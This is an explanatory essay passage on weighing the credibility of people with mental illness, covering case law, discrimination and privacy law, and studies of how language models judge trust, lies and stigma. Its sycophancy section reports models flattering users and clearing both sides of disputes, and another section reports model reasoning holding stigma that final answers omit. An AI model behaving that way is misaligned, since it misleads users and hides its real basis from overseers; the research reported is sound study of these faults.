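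Depression has similar effects. *Cognitive remission* reports deficits of 0.34 to 0.65 in memory, attention and planning while people are depressed, and *Characterizing neurocognitive impairment in young people with major depression* cites gaps of 0.39 to 0.59 in adults who have recovered. *Reduced specificity and increased overgenerality of autobiographical memory* reports that people who have recovered also remember their lives in slightly more general terms, although the effect was about 0.25 and barely distinguishable from zero. A listener could mistake this for evasion if, for example, someone recalled that the manager "was always changing things" but not what he changed on a particular day.

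The effect of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on memory depends a lot on what is being remembered. *Memory for emotionally neutral information in posttraumatic stress disorder* (2007) pooled 27 studies and found a small to moderate memory deficit. *What Drives False Memories in Psychopathology?* (Otgaar, Muris and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on false memories in people with PTSD, depression or a history of trauma. These groups had more false memories than others when the material was emotional and related to things they already knew, but not consistently when it was neutral. For people in these groups, a false memory about an assault is therefore a more realistic concern than one about invoice numbers.

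Healthy people make many of the same mistakes. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, researchers gave 213 soldiers false information about an event during their deployment. All of them said at the time that they had not experienced it, but seven months later 55 (26%) said they had. Severity of PTSD symptoms did not by itself predict who would change their answer, though it played a part in combination with stressful experiences on deployment. In *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, people who had watched a seizure got about two-thirds of the details right immediately afterwards and 53% right seven weeks later. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

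Treating a tendency to false memory as a single trait is also risky. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) gave 120 people two common tests. One measures how often people remember words that were not on a list, and the other measures how often they misremember a film after being given false information about it. Scores on the two were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A group's poor result on a word list therefore doesn't establish that its members would adopt office gossip as their own memory.

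### When illness does matter

Suppose Reyes accused the manager during a manic episode, when she believed the invoice numbers contained secret messages about her. Her conviction that he was guilty would be very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the delusion could have produced it whether or not he had done anything wrong. A model that always treated her diagnosis as irrelevant would make a serious mistake here.

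But the delusion has to concern the matter she reports. If she believed that her neighbours were poisoning her but described the invoices in ordinary terms, her account would deserve more weight, though less than if she were well. Even a claim that sounds delusional can be true. Psychologists call this the "Martha Mitchell effect", after the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general. People dismissed her claims of wrongdoing around the White House as signs of mental illness, but the Watergate scandal later showed that some of them were true.

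Alcohol, a high fever or a new sedative can also impair perception in someone who has never seen a psychiatrist. So it is more useful to ask what a person could see and understand at the time than whether she has a diagnosis. A friend might know that Reyes had stopped sleeping and was talking about hidden messages, but the colleague has reported nothing like that.

### Victims whom others disbelieve

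Disbelief can be especially harmful to people with serious mental illness because they are often victims of crime. *Criminal Victimisation in People with Severe Mental Illness* surveyed 956 Dutch outpatients, 47% of whom said they had been victims in the past year. After adjustment for demographic differences, patients were 4.85 times as likely as the general population to report a physical assault and 3.94 times as likely to report sexual harassment or assault. *Risk of Criminal Victimisation in Outpatients with Common Mental Health Disorders* found that 33% of psychiatric outpatients in Amsterdam, including people with depression, reported being victims of violent crime within a year, compared with 9.5% of the local population.

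*A case-linkage study of crime victimisation in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* cites estimates of victimisation ranging from 4.3% to 97%, depending on the method. It also reports that people with severe mental illness are more likely to suffer violence than to commit violent crimes. The Dutch surveys relied on patients' own accounts, so anyone who already distrusts patients will also distrust the surveys.

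If the Dutch ratio for assaults is roughly right, it affects how police should treat a patient's complaint. If patients and other people are equally likely to go to the police after an assault, patients would make almost five times as many true reports per person. A patient's report would then be less likely to be true than someone else's only if the ratio for false reports were even higher. This argument gives Reyes little support, because she is reporting a fraud on her employer and not an attack on herself.

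Learning of a diagnosis can make people less sceptical. In a 2019 experiment by Maras, Marshall and Sands, 160 people read about a defendant who behaved oddly in court. Those who learned that he was autistic, and read an explanation of autism, rated him as more honest and were less likely to find him guilty. Something similar might happen with developmental language disorder, a difficulty in using or understanding language that is common among young offenders. Horsham, Maras and colleagues (2025) note in *Mock Juror Perceptions of a Young Defendant With Developmental Language Disorder* that the disorder often goes undiagnosed, and that courts may not think a diagnosis relevant enough to mention to jurors. Jurors who don't know about the disorder could mistake a halting answer for a lie.

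Neither condition is a mental illness, and the explanation may have helped the autistic defendant more than the label did. The colleague gives a label without an explanation, and Reyes has done nothing odd that needs excusing. In her case, the word "bipolar" is more likely to lead to testimonial injustice.

### Psychiatric evidence in court

American courts allow lawyers to challenge a witness with psychiatric evidence if it bears on her ability to perceive, remember or describe events. *Admissibility of a Witness's Mental Health History for Purposes of Impeachment* traces the practice to the trial of Alger Hiss, a former American official accused of lying about passing secrets to a Soviet agent. The judge let a psychiatrist testify about Hiss's main accuser, Whittaker Chambers, but the jury still convicted Hiss.

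The facts of the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Lindstrom* (1983) resemble those of the invoice case. A woman who ran a physical therapy clinic in Florida accused its owners of altering records and inflating bills to defraud insurers, and she became the main witness at their trial. She had been in psychiatric hospitals several times, and her records described delusions and paranoia during the years she was helping investigators. The defence argued that she was pursuing a vendetta. The trial judge let lawyers ask about some of her hospital stays but kept several sets of psychiatric records from them. He also barred them from asking whether she had offered $3,000 to have her lover's wife killed.

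The appeals court overturned the convictions because the jurors had too little information to judge whether the witness was describing real events. It agreed that Rule 608 did not govern the psychiatric evidence, which concerned her mental capacity to tell the truth and not her character. In *United States v. Love* (2003), the Eighth Circuit likewise held that a question about a witness's disability did not raise an issue of character, so Rule 608's ban on using outside evidence to contradict the witness did not apply.

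Timing mattered in *Lindstrom*. The court contrasted the woman's continuing illness with that of a witness in an earlier case, *United States v. Diecidue*, who had spent four months in hospital twelve years before the events and had needed no treatment since. The *Diecidue* court excluded his records because they were too remote from what he was testifying about.

Some of the psychiatry in *Lindstrom* is out of date. The court quotes a 1960 list that includes "most or all of the neuroses" among conditions that may materially affect testimony, which is far broader than the research on depression or PTSD would justify. The opinion is more persuasive on the woman's own symptoms, which included intense distrust of doctors and lawyers while she was accusing a lawyer of fraud. The alleged offer to pay for a killing would damage any witness's credibility, with or without a diagnosis.

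A mentally ill person may still testify, and the court in *United States v. Gutman* noted that judges should rarely require a psychiatric examination as a condition of testifying. Such an examination may not settle much anyway. *Credibility and incredibility*, an article in a psychiatric journal, describes a longstanding controversy over whether psychiatrists can accurately judge complainants' credibility. If psychiatrists struggle to judge credibility after meeting a witness, a chatbot has little chance of judging it from one line about a hospital stay.

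English courts have considered a similar question. In *Toohey v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1965), men accused of assaulting a teenager with intent to rob him said they had been trying to help him when he became hysterical. The trial judge stopped a doctor from testifying that the boy was prone to hysteria. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the convictions. Lord Pearce reasoned that if a doctor could tell a jury that a witness had a cataract and could not have seen what he described, a doctor should also be able to tell them that a mental illness made a witness's evidence unreliable.

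The Court of Appeal's *Pinfold & Anor v R* (2003) shows that a diagnosis does not settle whether a witness is credible. John Childs had pleaded guilty to six murders and testified that two other men took part in some of them. Years later, the two men sought to use medical evidence about his reliability. Under a test the court adopted from an earlier case, an abnormality need not fit a recognized category, but it must be one that might make the evidence unreliable. An antisocial personality disorder, for example, doesn't necessarily make someone a compulsive liar. The abnormality must also be far outside the normal range, and its history can't rest only on the person's own account. The court quashed both men's convictions.

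### Who may read therapy notes

Relevant psychiatric evidence may still be off limits to a court. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man shot dead by a police officer sued her and asked for notes from her counselling sessions after the shooting. The US Supreme Court held that federal law protects confidential conversations between patients and licensed psychotherapists, including clinical social workers. It refused to let judges weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence, because patients would then not know in advance whether their words would stay confidential.

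*Lindstrom* was decided thirteen years before *Jaffee*, so its view that a witness's privacy must give way to a defendant's rights is now less secure. *Jaffee* was a civil case, and lower courts have disagreed about whether the privilege also holds against a criminal defendant who needs the notes to challenge a witness. The privilege protects what a patient tells her therapist, but usually not the fact or dates of her treatment.

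Other countries have special rules for the private records of people who report sexual offences. In Canada, a defendant who wants a complainant's records must persuade a judge that they are likely to be relevant and that justice requires their release. Parliament listed arguments that are not enough on their own, including that the records concern psychiatric treatment or that they may relate to the complainant's credibility. In England and Wales, the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 raised the standard for police requests for a victim's counselling notes. Officers must have reason to believe that the notes are likely to have substantial value as evidence.

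These rules apply to lawyers, police and courts, but not to a colleague who types a rumour about Reyes's treatment into a chatbot. If any law covers that, it is privacy law.

### Disability discrimination

Employers have less freedom than colleagues to ask about someone's mental health. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers private employers with at least 15 employees, as well as state and local governments. Before offering someone a job, they may not ask whether she has a disability. After making an offer, they may ask medical questions if they ask everyone entering the same kind of job. Once she starts work, their questions must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these rules, counts asking a coworker or relative about an employee's disability as a medical inquiry. A manager who had an AI system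 search the web for Reyes's psychiatric history would arguably be making a medical inquiry too.

The ADA protects people with a record of a disability as well as those who have one now, so Reyes could be covered even if she had been well for years. It also protects people whom an employer merely regards as disabled. If Reyes's employer dismissed her because of a false rumour that she had bipolar disorder, she could sue. This last protection does not cover conditions that are both minor and expected to last six months or less, and it doesn't entitle anyone to adjustments at work.

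Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to employers of any size and generally forbids them to ask about an applicant's health before offering a job, except for limited purposes such as checking whether she can do an essential part of the work. It protects people with past disabilities, and in *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019) the Court of Appeal accepted that it also covers people an employer wrongly perceives as disabled. The ban on health questions applies only to recruitment, but an employer who disciplined Reyes because of her diagnosis could still be liable for discrimination.

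These laws usually don't apply to private people. A man who asks a chatbot whether his sister's bipolar disorder makes her unreliable has no duty to her under either Act. For colleagues, liability depends on the country. American courts generally don't hold individual coworkers liable under the ADA's employment rules, but the Equality Act can make an employee personally liable for discrimination or harassment at work. A British employee who spread Reyes's diagnosis around the office to discredit her could therefore be liable along with the company.

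### What a model should make of the hospital stay

The colleague's remark about the hospital stay should barely change his view of the invoices. Suppose he would think they were 20% likely to be false without Reyes's accusation, and 90% likely with it if he knew she was well when she examined them. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance she was seriously ill at the time, in which case her accusation would be no evidence either way. His estimate should then be 95% of 90 plus 5% of 20, or 86.5%. The 5% is only an illustration, but a hospital stay of unknown date gives him little reason to choose a much higher figure.

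It would help to know when she was in hospital. If the stay was twelve years ago and she has been well since, it resembles the one the judges excluded in *Diecidue*, and a model should give it almost no weight. If she left hospital last week, there is more reason to ask how she was when she examined the invoices. But a model shouldn't encourage the colleague to dig for her medical history, because someone can check the invoices without it. If her account includes things that could not have happened, someone she trusts should also find out whether she is all right.

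A model should be more restrictive if Reyes's employer is asking. It should leave her diagnosis out of its assessment and warn that acting on the diagnosis could be unlawful. The employer can still ask Reyes which invoices she means and what she noticed about them.

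## How accurately and evenly language models judge people

An employer who wants a diagnosis left out of an answer has to rely on the model to omit it and to judge the remaining evidence well. Whether models can do this is hard to check, because researchers seldom know if someone in Reyes's position was telling the truth. They do know in lie-detection experiments, where judges try to work out which volunteers are lying.

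### People and algorithms as lie detectors

People are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether statements were true. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Police officers and other professionals did about as well as everyone else. Someone who can check records such as invoices has much better evidence than these judges, who usually had only a stranger's words and manner.

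The same tendency makes people slow to accuse others of lying, and an algorithm can change that. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart. The model was right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also had about 2,000 other people judge the statements. Those who worked alone called only 19% false, although they knew half were.

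Another group always saw the algorithm's verdict first. More than 40% of them made an accusation when the algorithm had flagged a lie, compared with 13% when it had not. A further group could choose whether to see the verdict. Only about a third chose to, but about 85% of those people made an accusation when the algorithm flagged a lie.

The colleague most resembles the people who asked for the verdict, since he asked a chatbot for one. An algorithm that is right two-thirds of the time would often mislead him. If 100 of 1,000 accusations are false and the algorithm is equally accurate on true and false ones, it would flag about 67 of the false accusations as false, but also about 300 of the true ones.

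Later research suggests that a general-purpose model's errors depend heavily on the setting. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine ran 12 studies for *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. Its accuracy was highest, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, and it believed most of them. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. In one test with a realistic share of liars, its accuracy fell to 15.9%. Newer models may well do better, but a model that becomes suspicious whenever the subject is cheating would judge an accusation about invoices poorly.

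### What makes a model trust someone

Lerman and Dover studied trust more broadly, using invented people. They gave each model a short description of a person and asked it to decide how far to trust a senior manager, how much to lend a friend starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's nonprofit, how many days to travel with a trip instructor, or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. The model then rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity on a questionnaire.

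Each description made the person high or low on each of those three traits and gave a gender, an age of 20, 40 or 60, and a religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), for 144 combinations. Each of five models from OpenAI and Google judged every combination 12 times in each of the five scenarios, for a total of 43,200 trials. About 1,000 human participants, roughly 200 per scenario, judged some of the same descriptions.

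The models responded to the descriptions more strongly than people did. On a five-point scale, they rated managers described as competent 3.58 points more competent than those described as incompetent, while people's ratings differed by 1.57 points. Higher competence and integrity generally led both models and people to trust someone more. Benevolence mattered less, and in the loan scenario it could count against the applicant. With the other traits held constant, each extra point of benevolence reduced the amount GPT-5 would lend by about $1,900.

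The models' answers were also more predictable than people's. In the babysitter scenario, the three traits and the demographic details explained 56% to 84% of the variation in each model's answers, but only 21% of the variation in the human answers. Some of this gap is expected, because each model answered repeatedly while the human answers came from about 200 different people.

The models were arguably better than people at judging each trait separately. The descriptions varied the three traits independently, so a strong correlation between the ratings suggests that judges let one trait affect their view of another. In the loan scenario, ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.87 for people and 0.48 to 0.72 for the models. A model may therefore be somewhat less likely than the people at Reyes's office to conclude that she is dishonest because she is "difficult".

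Religion, age and gender made a large difference to how much the models lent. The table shows how many dollars more or less each model lent, after accounting for its ratings of the person's traits. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Judge | Man rather than woman | Aged 60 rather than 20 | Muslim rather than Christian | Jewish rather than Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
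| GPT-5 | +5,415 | +23,155 | −6,156 | +3,017* |
| GPT-4o mini | +2,676 | +16,626 | −4,955 | +1,749 |
| o3-mini | +7,302 | +34,683 | −554* | +13,860 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +1,912 | +10,788 | −275* | +2,619 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +7,684 | +14,517 | +925* | +13,094 |
| Human participants | −4,270* | −4,174* | +3,746* | +4,518* |

All five models lent more to men and to older people. Some of the age difference might be defensible, since a 60-year-old may have more business experience, but it is hard to see a similar defence for the differences by religion. Gender, age and religion had almost no effect on trust in the manager and little effect on trust in the babysitter. Gemini 2 Flash lent more to older applicants but recommended about 18 fewer days with a 60-year-old trip instructor than with a 20-year-old.

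Lerman and Dover conclude that the models showed stronger demographic biases than people did. The results support this less firmly for gender than for age. Only 201 people took part in the loan scenario, and they lent women $4,270 more than men on average. The margin of error was wide enough to include no difference, or a difference twice as large. The participants may therefore have had biases that the study was too small to detect.

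The study measured what makes a model trust someone, but it had no right answers to compare the models' judgments with. The descriptions presented each person's traits as facts, and the models mostly accepted them. If the colleague tells a model that Reyes has poor integrity, the model is likely to trust her less, whether or not he is right.

### Credible outlets and credible-sounding writing

News outlets offer a better check on accuracy, because expert raters have already assessed many of them. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the home pages of 2,302 outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses outlets on criteria such as accuracy, transparency and corrections.

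The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considered unreliable. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable. For 977 outlets, the researchers also had ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service. The models agreed with it on more than 90% of the outlets it rated high or low in credibility. But GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, and Llama 3.1 called 66% of them unreliable.

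All three models also misjudged reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. When asked which words on the home page had influenced their judgment, the models often listed political terms such as "Trump" and "deep state" for outlets they considered unreliable. These words may be more common in poor journalism on average, but careful outlets also have to use them when they cover politics.

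Outlets are much easier to judge than people. An outlet publishes many articles that a rater can check against a fixed set of criteria, and its home page shows some of its work. The colleague has given the model none of Reyes's work, only other people's descriptions of her. If models struggle with outlets of middling credibility, they are unlikely to judge a private person well from three doubtful claims.

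Models may also respond to how trustworthy a piece of writing sounds. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, studied 1,400 accounts of people's experiences with purchases, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. They tested three small models, and a simple classifier using internal activity from the most informative part of each model predicted whether readers had trusted an account with 62% to 67% accuracy.

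The ratings recorded readers' impressions, and nobody checked whether the accounts were true. People are poor at detecting lies, so a model that learned to match their ratings could easily learn their mistakes too. It might then rate a clear, confident account from the manager as more credible than a hesitant one from Reyes, even if hers was accurate.

### No error rate for real, named people

None of these studies tested a model's verdict on a real person it knew by name. Von Schenk and Markowitz used real speakers, but the models judged them as strangers, without a personal history. Lerman and Dover's subjects were invented, and Loru's were organizations. A developer therefore can't learn from these results how often a model would be wrong about someone like Reyes, or whether it would be wrong more often about some groups than others.

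A proper test would need accusations that investigators had later confirmed or disproved, such as closed fraud cases. Researchers could show a model each accusation with and without the accuser's history and compare the accuracy of its answers. They would need to exclude cases that appeared in the training data, because the model might recall the outcome. They would also need permission to use people's private records, which may be the hardest part.

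### Stigma towards mental illness

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how models respond to mental illness. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, they gave five models descriptions of people with symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and, for comparison, people with only ordinary troubles. They asked the models questions from an American survey about stigma, such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person and whether the person was likely to be violent.

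GPT-4o gave a stigmatizing answer 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model than most of the others, did so 75% of the time. With one exception, the models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. They showed none towards people with ordinary troubles. The models gave stigmatizing answers even though they had been instructed not to stigmatize people, in line with clinical guidelines.

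The questions were about closeness and danger, not whether the person would tell the truth. The person with schizophrenia had also been hearing voices for six months, whereas Reyes may have been well for years. The results are still concerning because a model that associates mental illness with danger may also associate it with unreliability.

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5. They added four conditions, including bipolar disorder, and asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. Two clinical psychologists helped define what counted as stigma, and Opus 4.5 then labelled examples of it in the models' reasoning.

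The models' reasoning contained substantially more stigma than their final answers. The more capable Claude models gave better answers than the others, but their reasoning did not improve to the same degree. In one example, a model said it would probably welcome a depressed woman into the family because her illness was treatable, which implies that an untreatable illness would be a reason to reject her. In another, a model inferred that a man with an alcohol problem would be unreliable at work because he had cancelled plans with his family. The second example comes closest to a judgment of credibility.

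Some of what the study counted as stigma looks more like ordinary caution. Someone who is often hung over may well be less reliable at work. Bipolar disorder received some of the most stigma labels, mainly because the models treated the behaviour in the description as a symptom. But the researchers wrote that description to portray bipolar disorder, so it seems harsh to count recognizing it as stigma. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, funded and conducted the research.

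Still, the gap between a model's reasoning and its answers is a reason to doubt that it ignored Reyes's hospital stay, even if it wrote that it did. A developer who tested only the final answers could miss the problem.

Results may also depend on the language of the question and the kind of decision. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) found that GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3 gave more stigmatizing responses in Chinese than in English. *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder* (Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 recommended a narrow range of jobs to people with schizophrenia. The models did something similar in comparison tests unrelated to psychiatry, so stigma about mental illness can't be the whole explanation.

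### When a model hears only one side

A model may also misjudge an absent person because it has only the asker's account. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, makes this worse. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks how to approach a "difficult" coworker. A model that only offers tips has accepted that the coworker is difficult. In their tests on requests for personal advice, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers, while human advisers did so in 60%.

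Those researchers also used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models cleared the writer 42% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. A later paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports an average of 51% for 11 models on 2,000 such posts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

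The Reddit verdicts are an imperfect standard, because the readers also heard only the writer's side. A stricter test gives the model each side's account of the same dispute in turn. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains, a model that favours both users makes inconsistent moral judgments. The test can therefore detect sycophancy even if nobody knows who was right. It would work for the two brothers and their loan if each wrote down his version.

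Instructions can produce a lot of this inconsistency. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model set up to be highly sycophantic cleared both sides in 998 of 1,591 disputes, or 63%. That figure shows what could happen if a company tuned a chatbot to please its users, not how a normal chatbot behaves.

Some measures of sycophancy are too broad. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the test introduced by Cheng, Yu and colleagues counts warmth as sycophancy. A model can acknowledge that the colleague is worried without agreeing that Reyes is lying. This criticism applies to the scores for emotional support and much less to the finding that models cleared people that readers had blamed.

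Sycophantic answers also affect the people who read them. In one of the 2025 experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to a less agreeable one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic version was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet people rated its answers 9% better and trusted it more, so companies have a commercial reason to keep their models agreeable. More than 2,400 people took part in the full set of experiments, according to Stanford (2026), the university where most of the researchers work.

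These studies measured whether models approved of the asker's own behaviour, but the colleague is asking about someone else's. A model might challenge a suspicion about Reyes more readily than it would criticize the person it is talking to. But if it tends to agree with whoever is asking, it would rate Reyes as credible when she describes the accusation and unreliable when the manager does. The colleague could notice this only by also telling the story from her side.

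### Why no judge can be fair in every sense

Even if developers removed all the stigma and sycophancy from a model, it could still treat groups unequally, because some reasonable standards of fairness conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and Alexandra Chouldechova proved another in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

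Both followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The software's maker replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. The two claims could both be true, because ProPublica measured errors among people who did not reoffend, while the company measured accuracy among people who scored high.

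The same conflict would arise for a model that labels people credible. Suppose it judges two groups of 1,000 speakers, with 900 truthful speakers in the first and 600 in the second. In both groups, 95% of the speakers it labels credible are truthful, and it labels 90% of the truthful speakers credible. The model treats the groups equally by these two standards.

The first group has 900 truthful people and 100 untruthful people. The model gives the label to 810 of the truthful people. Since the label is right 95% of the time, about 853 people receive it in total, including about 43 untruthful people, or 43% of the untruthful people in the group. The second group has 600 truthful people and 400 untruthful people. The model gives the label to 540 of the truthful people and about 28 of the untruthful people, which is only 7% of the untruthful people in that group.

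In general, let *p* be the share of a group that is truthful, *t* the share of truthful people who receive the label, and *v* the share of labels that are right. The share of untruthful people whom the model believes is then:

*t* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this share must differ too, unless no truthful person receives the label or the label is never wrong. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies equally to a human judge.

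If a speaker from the first group falsely accuses a manager, the model has a 43% chance of believing the accusation, compared with 7% for a speaker from the second group. A developer could fix this by lowering the first group's rate to 7%, with the model still believing 90% of truthful speakers in both groups. The label would then be more reliable for the first group, where it would be right about 99% of the time, than for the second, where it would still be right only 95% of the time.

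People who don't receive the label face another inequality. In the original example, about 61% of them in the first group are telling the truth, compared with 14% in the second. An employer who treated a missing label as a sign of lying would therefore be wrong about most of the unlabeled people in the first, more truthful group.

The 90% and 60% figures are invented, and nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real groups. Past decisions about whom to believe would be a poor source for them, for the reason Simon-Kerr gives. Even equally honest groups may have different figures, because people ask about them in different situations. If people consult a model about one group mainly after serious accusations, and about another mainly when hiring babysitters, the two sets of cases could contain very different shares of false statements.

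Better evidence reduces the conflict. If the label were right 99.5% of the time, the model would believe about 4% of untruthful speakers in the first group and less than 1% in the second. Reyes's reputation and medical history are very unlikely to support that level of accuracy, but a supplier's delivery records might come close.

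## What privacy, credit-reporting, AI and defamation law require

An employer that relied on a mistaken verdict about Reyes could break the law as well as treat her unfairly. Legal duties depend largely on who used the model and what they did with its answer. The colleague is a private asker, and his employer would be a deployer, the European Union's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model and often runs the chatbot. Most legal duties fall on deployers and developers, and a private asker has few until he repeats what the model told him.

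### Private questions and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Opinions about a person count as personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's script were information about the trainee. A verdict that Reyes is unreliable would likewise be her personal data. If her employer kept it on file, she could usually demand a copy. The employer would also have to tell her about it within a month, unless doing so would seriously damage an investigation.

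The GDPR does not cover a "purely personal or household activity", so it does not apply when the sister asks about her two brothers. The colleague's position is less certain because his question is about work. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer wrote on her web pages that someone she worked with had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that this was health data and that the exemption did not apply, because anyone on the internet could read the pages. A private question to a chatbot is closer to ordinary gossip, but the colleague would lose any exemption he had if he posted the answer publicly.

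The exemption protects the person asking, but not the company that runs the chatbot. Once the colleague tells the chatbot about the hospital stay, the developer holds health data about someone who isn't its customer. If an employer licenses the model for its own purposes, the employer is usually the data controller and the developer acts on the employer's instructions.

### The duty to be accurate

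Controllers must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase mistakes without delay. This duty covers an employer that keeps a verdict about Reyes on file and a developer whose chatbot makes claims about her. It is easier to apply to facts than to judgments. Reyes could prove that she has no fraud conviction, but she would struggle to prove that "untrustworthy" is inaccurate, so she would do better to challenge the facts behind that judgment.

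The best-known complaint about invented facts concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. Holmen does have three sons and come from Trondheim, where the story was set, but nobody has ever accused him of a crime. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

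OpenAI warns users that its answers may not accurately reflect real people, which noyb takes as an admission that the company can't meet its duty of accuracy. A noyb lawyer, quoted in Dawn (2025), said that showing users a "tiny" disclaimer "clearly isn't enough". The argument is strong because the GDPR makes no exception for inaccurate data that come with a warning. OpenAI could still argue about which steps are reasonable when a model can generate a different false story each time.

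The evidence in the case is limited. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that noyb released a screenshot but not the whole conversation, and that The Decoder could not reproduce the story with five chatbots. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it began searching the web.

Lawyers also disagree about whether every invented statement is personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A murder conviction attached to a man's full name and home town looks factual. They reported in October 2026 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was now handling the complaint. The rules may change before the regulator decides. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency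 of the EU Council would put AI companies' profits ahead of people's rights.

### Health and criminal records

The GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the information public herself. An employer may also use health data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet its duties under employment law. A rumour about a hospital stay does not obviously fit any of these exceptions. Reyes's employer might argue that it needed the information in case the manager sued, but it would have to show a real need, and it can check the invoices without the rumour.

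A separate rule lets companies use data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), a case about Google search results, the Court held that this rule covers reports of an investigation or trial even if no conviction followed. A European version of Stud or Dud would therefore need specific legal authority to report a dismissed drink-driving charge. The Court let search engines wait until someone objected to a link before checking it. Developers may hope for the same treatment, but their case is weaker because a chatbot writes its own account of a person.

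HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, does not give Americans similar protection, though some assume it does. It binds health-care providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle records for them. It does not cover the colleague, or Reyes's employer when it acts as her employer. It usually doesn't cover a chatbot's developer either, unless the developer has contracted to handle records for an organization such as a hospital. If a nurse leaked the record of Reyes's stay, the hospital might be held responsible under HIPAA, but the law would not stop the colleague from typing what he had heard into a chatbot. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act restricts many companies that collect consumers' health data, although it does not cover people in their role as employees.

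### Scores that make the decision

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan or a job. A controller may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must generally be able to reach a human and contest the result. The controller may use health data in such a decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

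A company that sells credibility scores could be making automated decisions under EU law, even if its customers are free to ignore the scores. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case began when a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision, and the court disagreed. Otherwise the woman might have had no remedy, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

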